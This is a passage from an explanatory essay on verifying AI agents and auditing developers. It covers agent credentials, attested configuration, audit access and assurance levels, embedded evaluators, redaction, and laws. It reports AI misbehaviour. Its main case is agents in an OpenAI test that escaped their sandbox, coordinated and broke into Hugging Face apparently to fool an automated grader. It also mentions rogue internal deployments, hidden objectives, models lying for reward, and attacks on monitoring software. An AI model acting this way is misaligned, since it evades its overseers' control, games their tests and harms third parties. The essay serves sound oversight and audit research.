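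Amazon asked the court to rehear the case, arguing that website owners are "best positioned" to guard against rogue agents, according to MLex's *Amazon asks US appeals court to revisit case against Perplexity AI* (2026). MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left its ruling in place on 10 September. Eleven days later, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026), Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that evidence from Perplexity's own servers contradicted. The lawsuit continues, but without an order that keeps the Assistant out.

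### When the platform competes with the agents

In the same week, Amazon blocked Muse, an AI assistant from Meta. Constantin reports that Amazon complained that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had already said that Muse can't see passwords or payment methods. Amazon compared Muse to a food delivery app, which should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. But Muse's users already have Amazon accounts and only want software to use those accounts for them, so Amazon may be more like a shop that turns away customers who send an assistant.

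Amazon also has its own assistant, Alexa for Shopping, which it put in its search bar in May 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Puts Alexa Inside the Shopping Search Bar in AI Push* (2026). The consultant Scot Wingo, quoted in Modern Retail's *The Amazon Effect* (2025), thinks Amazon wants to be "the front door" to shopping and not just "the back end of the internet". One of Amazon's objections to Muse is that agents bypass the personalised parts of its pages. Amazon therefore has a commercial reason to exclude agents as well as a security reason to identify them, and outsiders can't tell from a block which reason prompted it.

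A platform in this position could publish its conditions for admission, apply them to its own assistant and justify each refusal with a reason that an independent body can review. Without such limits, an operator that honestly declares its agent may lose access while competitors that don't declare theirs keep it, so the rule would reward concealment.

The EU's Digital Markets Act already forbids the largest platforms from using sellers' non-public data to compete with them. But the rule wasn't written for buyers' agents, and it might not cover what the hotel's agent reveals while shopping for towels. It would be safer if a competing platform never received that information.

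### Proof of whom the agent acts for

A marketplace can then ask who sent the agent. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (Tobin South and colleagues, 2025) proposes extending OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the standards behind many "log in with" buttons. The agent would present three digital credentials: one for the user, one for the agent, and one in which the user authorises the agent to do particular things. The third could authorise the hotel's agent to buy linen until 1 March, and the hotel could revoke it at any time.

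This would catch an agent that uses a stolen account, falsely claims to represent the hotel or keeps acting after its authority has run out, but not a properly authorised agent that cheats.

The credentials expose the principal's identity, and if the third credential included the £5,000 approval limit, the marketplace would learn that too before the first bid. The hotel could instead prove its authority for each order after the price is settled. A buyer that wants to keep its purchases private, such as a hotel planning a new branch, could trade under a pseudonym if an identity provider knew its real name and would release it in a dispute.

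### An identifier with an incident record

Proof of authority covers only the present job, so the marketplace needs a lasting identifier to connect it with the agent's earlier ones. Alan Chan and colleagues made an early proposal for such identifiers in *IDs for AI Systems* (2024). They compared AI systems to aircraft, where an identifier can pick out one particular Boeing 747 and also lead to information about others of the same model. An AI system's identifier could similarly lead to its safety certificates, its past incidents and a contact for investigators.

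Suppose an agent pays the same invoice twice because of a faulty software update. If each agent had an identifier, the marketplace could find the 300 other agents that received the update and warn their operators. It could also refuse an agent it has already banned. An operator might try to escape a bad record by registering a new agent, so each identifier has to be linked to a company or person.

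Judging an agent by its complaints requires knowing how many deals it has made, a figure the marketplace has and individual traders don't. Ten complaints in 100,000 deals is a much better record than two in 200. Rivals may also complain dishonestly, so agents' operators need a way to contest complaints on the record, particularly if the marketplace is itself a rival.

If an agent used the same identifier everywhere, companies could combine their records of where the hotel shops. Using a different identifier on each site would prevent this, but then one marketplace couldn't see that another had banned the agent. An incident registry could keep the list linking the agent's identifiers and tell a marketplace only whether the agent has serious incidents elsewhere.

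### Attested configuration

An agent can keep its identifier while its model or instructions change. The most developed design for detecting this is the Agent Trust Infrastructure, or ATI, which Nguyen and Husain (2026), in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, built for agents that deal with other organisations. It works like this:

1. Each organisation issues certificates to its own agents and exchanges public keys with its partners. No central authority stands above them.
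2. The organisation records the agent's approved model, its tools and a hash of its system prompt in the agent's credential.
3. The agent signs each request and attaches a signed report of what it is running now. The receiving organisation refuses the request if the report doesn't match the credential.
4. While the job runs, ordinary software checks each tool call. For example, it refuses a request from one organisation to change another's records.
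5. The software logs each action it allows.

Nguyen and Husain tested a simulated version with 14 kinds of attack and five older language models. The share of attacks stopped rose from 43% to 84%, and normal tasks succeeded about as often as before. The clearest gain was against attacks that secretly replaced the agent's model. The new model did its job normally, so nobody could have noticed the change from its behaviour. The configuration check raised the share of these attacks stopped from zero to 100%. For attempts to alter the system prompt, the share rose from 27% to 100%. Prompt injection succeeded about half the time with or without the check.

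These results should be read cautiously because the whole simulation ran in a single process, and the software that Nguyen and Husain released for real use is separate from what they tested. The agent's host also writes the report, so a compromised host could falsify it. Remote attestation from a trusted execution environment (TEE) would make this harder, but ATI doesn't include it.

The agent's own organisation decides which configuration to approve, which creates a further problem for a marketplace. If the hotel's operator approved a prompt instructing the agent to cheat suppliers, the agent would still pass every check. ATI mainly catches changes made without the operator's knowledge.

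The marketplace would learn which model and tools the agent uses but not the text of its prompt. It would still see when the prompt changed. An operator that kept the price ceiling in the prompt would have to renew the approval every time the hotel adjusted the ceiling, so it would do better to keep such figures in a separate file and approve only the lasting instructions.

### Retained action logs

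The marketplace already has a record of every bid and purchase on its site. An agent's log would add what the agent did elsewhere, such as asking the mill for a price or searching a rival marketplace. This information could expose an agent that collects quotes for a competing seller, or two agents that agree on prices by email, but it would also reveal most of the hotel's purchasing business. So a marketplace has a much better case for requiring operators to keep a log than for requiring them to give the marketplace a copy.

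ATI's log reveals fairly little. Each entry records the agent, its model, the time, the tool and a hash of the tool's inputs. Here too, the software should add random text before hashing, so that nobody can discover a price by hashing likely values and comparing the results. Each entry also includes the previous entry's hash, which exposes any later edit. But entries can be deleted from the end without detection, and anyone with the organisation's signing key could replace the log with a false one. Regularly depositing the latest hash with the marketplace would limit both risks.

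Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026) propose a fuller record in *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*. In their design, the user, the agent and each outside service record their own part of a job, and a shared number links the records. Their May 2026 internet draft is a work in progress for the body that develops the internet's technical standards, and it expires on 19 November.

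For the towel order, an interaction record would contain the deputy housekeeper's request, a delegation record would show what authority the agent received, and an action record would describe the purchase. If the price had gone above £5,000, an authorisation transition record would show the manager's approval. An auditor could then follow the order from request to payment and check whether the agent had permission at each step. An independent service stores the records, and important ones also go into a public or shared log that nobody can alter unnoticed.

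| | ATI | The auditing draft |
|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Refuse bad requests as they arrive | Reconstruct a job afterwards |
| What it records | Agent, model, time, tool and hashed details | Conversations, actions, delegations and changes in permission |
| Who can read it | The organisation that keeps the log, and anyone it allows to check it | Authorised auditors |
| Memory | Not recorded | No separate record, but notes may appear in messages |
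| Reasoning trace | Not recorded, though a hash could be added | Only where the model exposes it |
| Evidence so far | Simulated attacks | Worked examples, no tests |

The shared number that links the draft's records is useful to an auditor, but Kuehlewind and Birkholz warn that it can also reveal to a spy how large a job is and who took part in it. They suggest using separate identifiers for each service, encrypting sensitive parts for a particular auditor and registering only a hash of each conversation. Even then, the registration shows that something happened at a certain time, so a competitor could infer from a burst of entries in February that the hotel is about to reopen. The design also can't force a dishonest service to record what it did.

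### Memory and reasoning traces

Neither design gives a marketplace access to an agent's memory or raw reasoning. Amazon's reported objections to Comet and Muse concern identification, login details and the use of account data, not the agents' memory or reasoning.

A marketplace would find it hard to justify routinely requiring every agent to share its memory or reasoning traces. The hotel agent's memory contains prices from other marketplaces, so a marketplace that collected every agent's memory could watch its rivals' business. Choosing agents by their traces would also make the traces less trustworthy. When complaints suggest that an agent has a hidden instruction, the marketplace can require a neutral model to search that agent's memory and report to an auditor.

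A marketplace can also forbid traders from demanding each other's memories or offering their own to win a sale, so that no seller can penalize the hotel for refusing to share its memories.

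## How much access an auditor needs

When a neutral model finds something suspicious in an agent's memory, a person still has to read the passage and decide what it means. The hotel would object if that person worked for the linen supplier, but it should find an auditor easier to accept. An auditor takes no part in the sale, so it gains nothing from learning the £9 ceiling. It can sign a confidentiality agreement, which the hotel can enforce in court. It can also tell the supplier that it found no instruction to cheat sellers, while keeping the agent's notes private.

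A developer might similarly use an auditor to show that no version of its model pursued a hidden goal during training. The evidence is too sensitive to publish, and outsiders have little reason to take the developer's word. A LessWrong post, *we need 3rd party training run assessments*, argues that an independent third party could review the internals and report only the conclusion.

Most proposals for AI audits concern these developers, not the small firms that build agents on their models. The linen supplier might learn from an audit of the developer whether the model tends to lie when it bargains. That audit couldn't rule out that the hotel's operator had told the agent to lie, because the instruction would be in the configuration or the memory. An auditor who examines the operator therefore needs the configuration, the memory and the action log, and may have little use for activations.

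### What testing from outside misses

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Stephen Casper and colleagues argued that auditors need to see inside a model. Black-box access lets an auditor send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds some of the model's internals, and white-box access adds all of them and lets the auditor train the model further. Casper and colleagues argued that black-box tests can miss failures that only unusual inputs trigger, and that these tests reveal little about why a model fails. They also asked for "outside-the-box" access, meaning information about how the developer built, tested and deployed the model.

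Rare failures show the difficulty. Suppose a buyer asks whether some towels are in stock, and a sales agent that has none falsely says "yes" once in every 1,000 conversations. An auditor who asks 300 times has a 74% chance of never hearing the lie, since

0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.74.

If a model gives a false "yes" 0.1% of the time, an auditor who sees only the model's answers would need to ask about 3,000 questions to have a 95% chance of getting one. With grey-box access, the auditor might also get log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to choose each possible next token. If the model answers without reasoning first, the auditor could read off the 0.1% chance after one question. The advantage is smaller for a lie that takes a whole paragraph, because there is no single probability to look up.

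Experiments since 2024 mostly support Casper and colleagues. Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data succeeded, and the fourth, which could only use the model through an API, failed. Four teams is a small sample, and the fourth lacked both the weights and the data, so the result doesn't show which mattered more. Che and colleagues (2025) found that 16 steps of further training could restore dangerous knowledge in models that had been trained to suppress it. An auditor with only black-box access, who couldn't run that training, might have reported that the knowledge was gone.

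Access to a model's internals doesn't guarantee that an audit will succeed. Even with Anthropic's tool for turning activations into text, auditors usually failed to find a hidden motive.

Some of the most useful audit work inside AI companies tests the software that monitors models rather than the models' internals. METR reports that one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own agents, and that a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee later spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities. These were in the monitoring software, so an outsider with perfect white-box access to the models could not have found them.

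### Three levels of access

Two papers from January 2026 try to define how much access is enough. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, deal with tests of whether a model could do serious harm, for example by helping with a cyberattack. They treat access to the model, information about it and time as separate things, because an auditor can have plenty of one and hardly any of another. They then propose three access levels:

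| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: inputs and outputs, sometimes with reasoning traces | Minimal | A minor update, or a new model with low systemic risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box: some internals, such as log-probabilities or some activations | Substantial | A significant jump in capabilities |
| AL3 | White-box: activations, gradients and further training | Comprehensive | A step change in capabilities, or a release that depends on the result |

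(Gradients are numbers that show how a small change to an input or a weight would change the output. They let an auditor search for harmful inputs instead of guessing.)

The information can include the model's training data, the developer's test results and how the safeguards work. For example, an auditor who knows that the developer tested a model only in English can start by testing it in other languages. Without such information, even an auditor with full access to the weights might repeat tests the developer has already run.

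The time auditors get varies widely. Some evaluations last more than 20 business days, but Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, and the UK's AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A short deadline prevents auditors from running some kinds of test, as well as from repeating tests, because an auditor who finds something odd on the fourth day has no time to design a new test for it.

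Black-box access may or may not include reasoning traces, so a contract would be safer if it specified "AL1 with raw traces" or "AL1 without raw traces". Whether the auditor gets those traces is one of the biggest differences in an audit of an agent, because the hotel's operator can't get them from a commercial developer at all.

Deeper access also creates risks for the developer. Log-probabilities can help someone work out a model's size and design. An auditor who can switch off a model's refusals could misuse the model, and one who works for several developers may unintentionally carry ideas from one to another. Charnock and colleagues think developers can probably manage these risks. An API can let auditors run white-box tools without giving them a copy of the weights, and other industries use temporary accounts, on-site reading rooms and records of who opened which file. These safeguards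 take staff time, which a large developer can spare more easily than the hotel's software firm.

### Four levels of assurance

An auditor can have excellent access to a model and still know little about the company that runs it. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, therefore grade audits by how much confidence they justify. They propose four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs:

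| Level | What the auditor needs | What the auditor can claim |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Some non-public information, with heavy reliance on what the company supplies | A particular system has certain properties, if the company's information is right |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a wider look at the company | A conclusion about risks across the company, with fewer assumptions |
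| AAL-3 | Access to the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks, with little taken for granted | A company-wide conclusion that depends much less on the company's honesty |
| AAL-4 | Enough verification to expose serious deception | The company has not deceived the auditor about anything material |

Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and recommend it as a baseline for developers of highly capable models. They want the leading developers to reach AAL-2 soon. Nobody can yet carry out an AAL-3 or AAL-4 audit, partly because the technology for checking a company's statements isn't ready.

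The two scales measure different things. A developer could give an auditor AL3 access to one model for a month, and the audit may still provide only AAL-1 assurance if the auditor has to take the developer's word that customers use this model and that no other model is running unmonitored inside the company. A supplier who reads "full white-box audit" on an operator's website should therefore ask what the auditor had to assume.

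Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to state the conditions under which their conclusions hold, and want those conclusions to lapse automatically when the conditions change. If an auditor approves the hotel's agent in January and the operator switches to a newer model in March, the January conclusion no longer applies to the agent buying towels. A hash of the approved configuration would let the supplier notice the change.

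Several contributors to *Frontier AI Auditing* work at METR or Apollo Research, which would carry out some of these audits. They have an interest in the proposal, but they also have more experience than most people with what companies withhold.

### What auditors have obtained

The first outside tests of leading models gave evaluators very little access. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* asked people not to describe METR's early work on GPT-4 and Claude as audits. The evaluators worked under a nondisclosure agreement, had no right to share their findings outside the companies and lacked the access they needed for a proper evaluation. There was no formal expectation that the results would affect whether a model was released.

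For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (October 2025), Anthropic supplied both the redacted and unredacted drafts of its report, so METR could see the material withheld from the public.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, describes the largest exercise so far. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, and METR could read their models' raw reasoning traces. METR concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, in which an agent runs without the company's permission or oversight. The agents couldn't yet have made such deployments very hard to shut down. METR says the companies gave it more direct access and more editorial independence than in its earlier work. But taking part was voluntary, and the process had no established template.

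Anthropic went further in October 2026, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like" access. The six evaluators have company equipment, desks in Anthropic's offices and the use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto what they publish, as Boero (2026) stresses in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, but it can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

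OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. On 16 November it signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but points out that in September OpenAI's chief executive had promised employee-level access. The agreements instead give each assessor the resources that it and OpenAI think its task needs.

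METR's task is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that OpenAI's own tests may have missed. It can sample checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training), transcripts from training and testing, and the records of OpenAI's monitors. Within those limits, METR decides what to look for. OpenAI has also provisionally agreed to another test of its monitors, following a proposal that METR published on 14 October.

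Training transcripts can reveal things that the finished model doesn't. Suppose a developer trains a model to haggle, and the model earns a higher reward each time it invents a rival offer. The transcripts would show both the lie and the reward. The finished model might lie only when it is unlikely to be caught, so an auditor who tested it for a week could easily miss the habit. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the finished model could not have caught recent incidents, such as one involving the AI company Hugging Face, because those incidents arose much earlier in development.

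The other pilots vary in length. Six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of whether OpenAI's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and attempts to game a reward. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every quarter.

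They also offer a useful rule, which is that evaluators should have the same access as the developer's own staff who do similar risk assessments. This is easier to apply than a list of documents, because the auditor doesn't need to know in advance which documents exist. The rule would work for the hotel's operator too. If its engineers can open the agent's memory to investigate a complaint, an auditor investigating the same complaint should be able to open it as well.

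### What a redaction statement tells the reader

An auditor who sees secrets has to leave some of them out of its report, so readers need a redaction statement, the auditor's published note on whether the audited company removed anything that mattered to the conclusions. Under the approach METR published in October 2026, a company may redact non-public information, but METR may disclose that the company did so and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing information.

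METR's recent reviews of Anthropic show how different these statements can be. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, on a single internal document. Anthropic had the right to redact any part of the review or block it, but it redacted nothing. The reviewers made only minor changes after Anthropic's comments, none of which affected their conclusions.

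Two weeks later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This time METR had extensive access. It could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that had most informed those conclusions. Anthropic said it did so because the confidential details could help its competitors develop AI faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though it found some of the redactions hard to describe without revealing the confidential details.

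The review with the weaker terms redacted nothing, while the one with much better access redacted a great deal. An auditor who sees more secrets has more to redact. Its conclusion may still be better founded, but readers can't check it as easily. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so it is a greater loss that other experts can't examine it.

A veto can mislead readers even if the company never uses it on the review they are reading. Suppose auditors write ten reviews, five of them unfavourable, and companies block three of the unfavourable ones. Readers would see seven reviews, five of them favourable, and every redaction statement on those seven could be accurate. Announcing each audit before it begins would help, because readers would notice if the report never appeared.

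Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, which Mowshowitz quotes, is more detailed. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not ask for this merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It can't publish what an employee told it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

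That last rule could matter a good deal because employees often know which problems the documents leave out, and an auditor may have no other way to confirm them. Letting the auditor report a refusal at least gives the company a reason not to refuse too often.

### Whether the evidence should be public

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, thinks reporting conclusions isn't enough (Cotra 2026, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*). She points out that there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI, and no shared technical standards for managing it. She also says developers' claims about this risk are mostly too vague to verify or disprove. She therefore wants outside investigators to work more like scientists, testing hypotheses and publishing as much of the evidence as possible.

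Cotra expects three benefits from this. Developers could learn each other's safety methods in enough detail to copy them, which is hard to arrange privately between competitors. Scientists outside the companies, who have less to gain from moving fast, could help set standards. Readers could also tell a lenient auditor from a careful one, which is hard when auditors publish only a verdict.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) instead proposes that auditors try to verify or falsify specific safety claims made by developers. At OpenAI, for example, Apollo will assess whether training rewarded the model for subverting its developers, and whether monitors would detect the reasoning behind an attempt to do so. These claims are more precise than most, but someone still has to decide how much evidence is enough to support them. Without an agreed standard, this is the kind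 of decision Cotra wants outsiders to be able to check.

Developers reply that some of the evidence is dangerous or commercially valuable. Anthropic says malicious actors could use some of its safety information, and that details of computing power and training are commercially sensitive. Its alternative to publishing everything is to give evaluators deep access and have them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions.

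Auditors can be a security risk. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its API keys in March and ran up a large bill on public models. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an access point that METR had left exposed by mistake. That attempt failed, and METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive in either case, but it considers both incidents near misses. An auditor with secrets from four leading developers would be an attractive target. Letting auditors work on the developer's own computers reduces this risk because they keep less sensitive data on their own systems.

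Cotra accepts that some redaction is unavoidable, so the dispute is largely about who decides what to redact and why. It seems reasonable to redact information about how to get round a safeguard. Information that would merely help a competitor is a harder case, because other developers may need it to make their own systems safer. But sharing it may also speed up a race that makes everyone less safe, so a developer's reason for withholding it isn't necessarily selfish.

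Cotra's argument is weaker for many questions about an ordinary agent. There is an agreed test for whether the hotel's agent has authority to spend £4,680, and the auditor's answer is useful without the evidence. Publishing the evidence would also expose the private data of people such as the head housekeeper, who would gain nothing from it. The argument applies more strongly to a verdict such as "this agent doesn't deceive sellers". An auditor that gives that verdict should at least publish what it counted as deception, how many conversations it read and how it chose them.

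### Who checks the auditor

Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate, or depend on it financially or operationally. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR fails a reasonable test of independence. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant would normally have to step aside from auditing people they had lived with or dated. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff and, above all, no authority over Anthropic that Anthropic couldn't revoke.

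METR's published work is some evidence against the suggestion that it is too friendly. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, but found the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate. It also noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR again agreed that the risk had been low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

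Anthropic can't have liked these findings, but it let METR publish them. The objection about authority still stands, because METR can tell the public that something is wrong but can't make Anthropic fix it or continue the arrangement. METR has raised about $71 million in commitments, which should help with staffing.

OpenAI's choice of Goodfire as an assessor raises a similar question. Goodfire studies the internals of models and will write mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, which Mowshowitz thinks looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a press report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned OpenAI down.

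Brundage and colleagues propose several remedies familiar from financial auditing. Auditors would disclose their financial relationships and wait before moving between an audit firm and a developer. Standard terms would stop developers from shopping around for a lenient auditor. A separate body would accredit auditors and could withdraw accreditation, much as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board supervises the firms that audit US companies. They also want urgent work on ways to pay auditors without making them depend on the company they audit.

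An auditor has a conflict of interest when it is hired by the operator it audits. A software firm that pays £5,000 for a certificate can switch auditors the next year if it doesn't get one. A marketplace could choose the auditor instead and charge all operators a fee, provided the marketplace doesn't sell goods itself.

### What the law requires

The law gives private auditors few rights. In the EU, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce systemic risks under the AI Act. They can show compliance by signing and following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The Code calls for external evaluators to have "appropriate" access, information and time. According to Charnock and colleagues, "appropriate" may mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative, and the Code doesn't explain what any of these involves.

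Charnock and colleagues match best practice to AL1, the state of the art to AL2 and more innovative methods to AL3. This is their own interpretation, and they expect the standards to change. If they are right, AL1, which is black-box access with minimal information, can count as appropriate, so an auditor who wants more will usually have to negotiate for it.

The European Commission has much stronger powers. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, it can evaluate a general-purpose model to investigate a systemic risk, or to judge compliance when the developer's documents aren't enough. It can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation and request access to the model, including its source code, through an API or other technical means. Since August 2026, it has been able to fine a developer for refusing access, by up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.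 But these powers concern the model, and they wouldn't obviously let the Commission's experts read the memory of the hotel's agent.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has applied to the most capable models since January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of any outside evaluators. The law doesn't require them to give outside evaluators access. A developer that removes trade secrets from these documents must describe and justify the redactions, as far as it can without revealing the secrets, and keep the unredacted originals for five years. An operator could voluntarily follow the same rule when it shares extracts from an agent's log.

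Most of the access auditors have today depends on promises. Anthropic cites its own commitment and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Neither gives auditors a right they could enforce in court if a developer changed its mind.

### Testing a secret model with secret tests

Some of these disputes arise because one side has to hand its secrets to the other. The developer doesn't want to give away its model, and the auditor doesn't want to give away its tests, because the developer could train the model to pass them. Christoph Schnabl and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, propose running both inside a TEE. Such an audit would work roughly like this:

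1. The developer and the auditor agree on a program that runs the tests and calculates a score. Both can inspect its source code.
2. Once remote attestation shows that this program is running, the developer sends its encrypted model and the auditor sends its encrypted tests. Only the program can decrypt them.
3. The program runs the tests. It releases the score with a hash of the model and a hash of the tests.
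4. A customer who later uses the model inside another TEE can compare its hash with the one in the audit.

The auditor learns almost nothing about the model from the score. A whole number from 0 to 1,000 carries at most about 10 bits, while a model with 8 billion parameters, stored at 4 bits each, contains 32 billion bits. The developer learns nothing about individual questions, as long as the program keeps no record the developer can read.

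Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype and ran standard tests on Llama 3.1, an open-weight model. The method's speed depends heavily on whether the trusted hardware includes a GPU, because large models run very slowly without one. If the slowdown were 7%, as for Omega, tests that normally take 100 hours would take 107, which is a small delay to accept for keeping the model secret.

Step 4 would help the linen supplier more than an ordinary audit report does, because the supplier could confirm that the hotel's agent runs on the same model the auditor tested instead of trusting the name in a model card. The supplier would still need a separate check of the agent's instructions.

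A fixed set of tests suits questions that the auditor can write down in advance. The agreed program could include white-box tools, such as a probe that reads activations, without showing the activations to anyone. But an auditor who notices something odd can't follow it up unless the program allows new questions, and allowing them gives a dishonest auditor more ways to extract the model. A trusted execution environment also can't replace conversations with the developer's engineers. The six METR evaluators at Anthropic, for example, can walk over to an engineer and ask why a test result looks strange.

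The same design could make it harder for an operator to reword its agent's notes until a neutral model answers "NO". If an auditor supplied the model's prompt and it stayed secret inside the TEE, the operator couldn't test rewordings against it. The operator would then have to trust the auditor not to ask about the hotel's price ceiling. A program that can output only "YES" or "NO", once per deal, would limit the damage if the auditor did ask.

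## Disclosure after an agent has caused harm

Auditors mostly examine agents before anything has gone wrong. Once an agent has harmed someone, the injured party has a stronger claim to see the agent's records, but it can usually ask for fewer of them because it knows roughly what happened and when. The mill needs to know only how its £7.20 price got out, not whether the hotel's agent generally keeps secrets.

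The best-documented case so far is an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of two models in an environment that should have kept their agents off the internet and apart from each other. The agents got out, exchanged messages and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. About 700 of them took part, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to attack anyone. They apparently did it mainly to learn how an automated scorer would grade their test, so that they could fool it.

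### Who learned what, and when

Hugging Face told the public about the break-in before it knew who was responsible. The dates below come from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and from Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 June | After an alert, OpenAI's response staff find that agents in a test are misusing an internal service, partly to exchange messages. They advise that the test can continue |
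| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the break-in affected OpenAI's own data |
| 19 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity inside its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI tells Hugging Face that the activity is probably connected to the break-in |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |
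| 29 July | Hugging Face publishes a technical account |
| 26 August | OpenAI and METR publish their reports |

OpenAI also shut down the misused service on 5 July and restarted the tests two days later. At that point, the leaders responsible for incident response didn't understand the importance of the agents' messages. OpenAI admits that some early signals could have led to a faster response. It held nearly all the evidence but took a week to notice the attack, so a duty to inform the injured party would not have helped during that week.

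### What the investigators could see

OpenAI asked two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine how the agents had behaved. Two METR employees and a Redwood researcher spent six days on OpenAI's premises. They received about 1,300 transcripts with raw reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent each other. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves, but they could ask for more data.

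They couldn't put questions to the unreleased research model that ran about 95% of the agents. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident and said that its own researchers couldn't use it either.

OpenAI set the dates in scope, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed on seven questions with the investigators. Six closely resembled questions METR had proposed in an earlier post. Those six covered which models took part, what instructions the models had, what they did and why, whether they worked together and whether they hid their actions. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour. The scope excluded similar behaviour during training since May and the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. The investigators also couldn't examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, or whether OpenAI's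 planned fixes would work.

The original plan gave the investigators only two days, during which they worked with transcripts OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and eventually supplied 1,196 transcripts, which it found with a simple search for agents that had used the main message board.

METR could check this larger set because it had a second record of the same events. It picked 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the action that wrote each one. It estimated from this sample that the agents in its transcripts produced well over 95% of the board's activity, and that the transcripts captured a bit over 90% of it. Anyone who receives an extract chosen by its holder could use the same method. For example, if the hotel's operator provided a log of the towel order, an investigator could pick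 messages from the marketplace's records and check whether the log contained them.

Reading the evidence was also expensive. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators gave most of the reading to AI agents, using about $400,000 worth of free credits from OpenAI. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5% of the agents in the attack. They made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. One failed to make clear that a change submitted with stolen credentials was malicious. METR noticed no outright lies but isn't confident that it would have. A small company that had been attacked could hardly pay for such an analysis, so a complete set of transcripts might be less useful to it than a reliable account of what the agents did to its systems.

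### What reached the public

The investigators' private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to thirty quotations to protect its intellectual property, so METR paraphrased some of the other passages in curly brackets. Readers of these paraphrases depend on METR's interpretation, and METR was sometimes unsure what part of the original meant.

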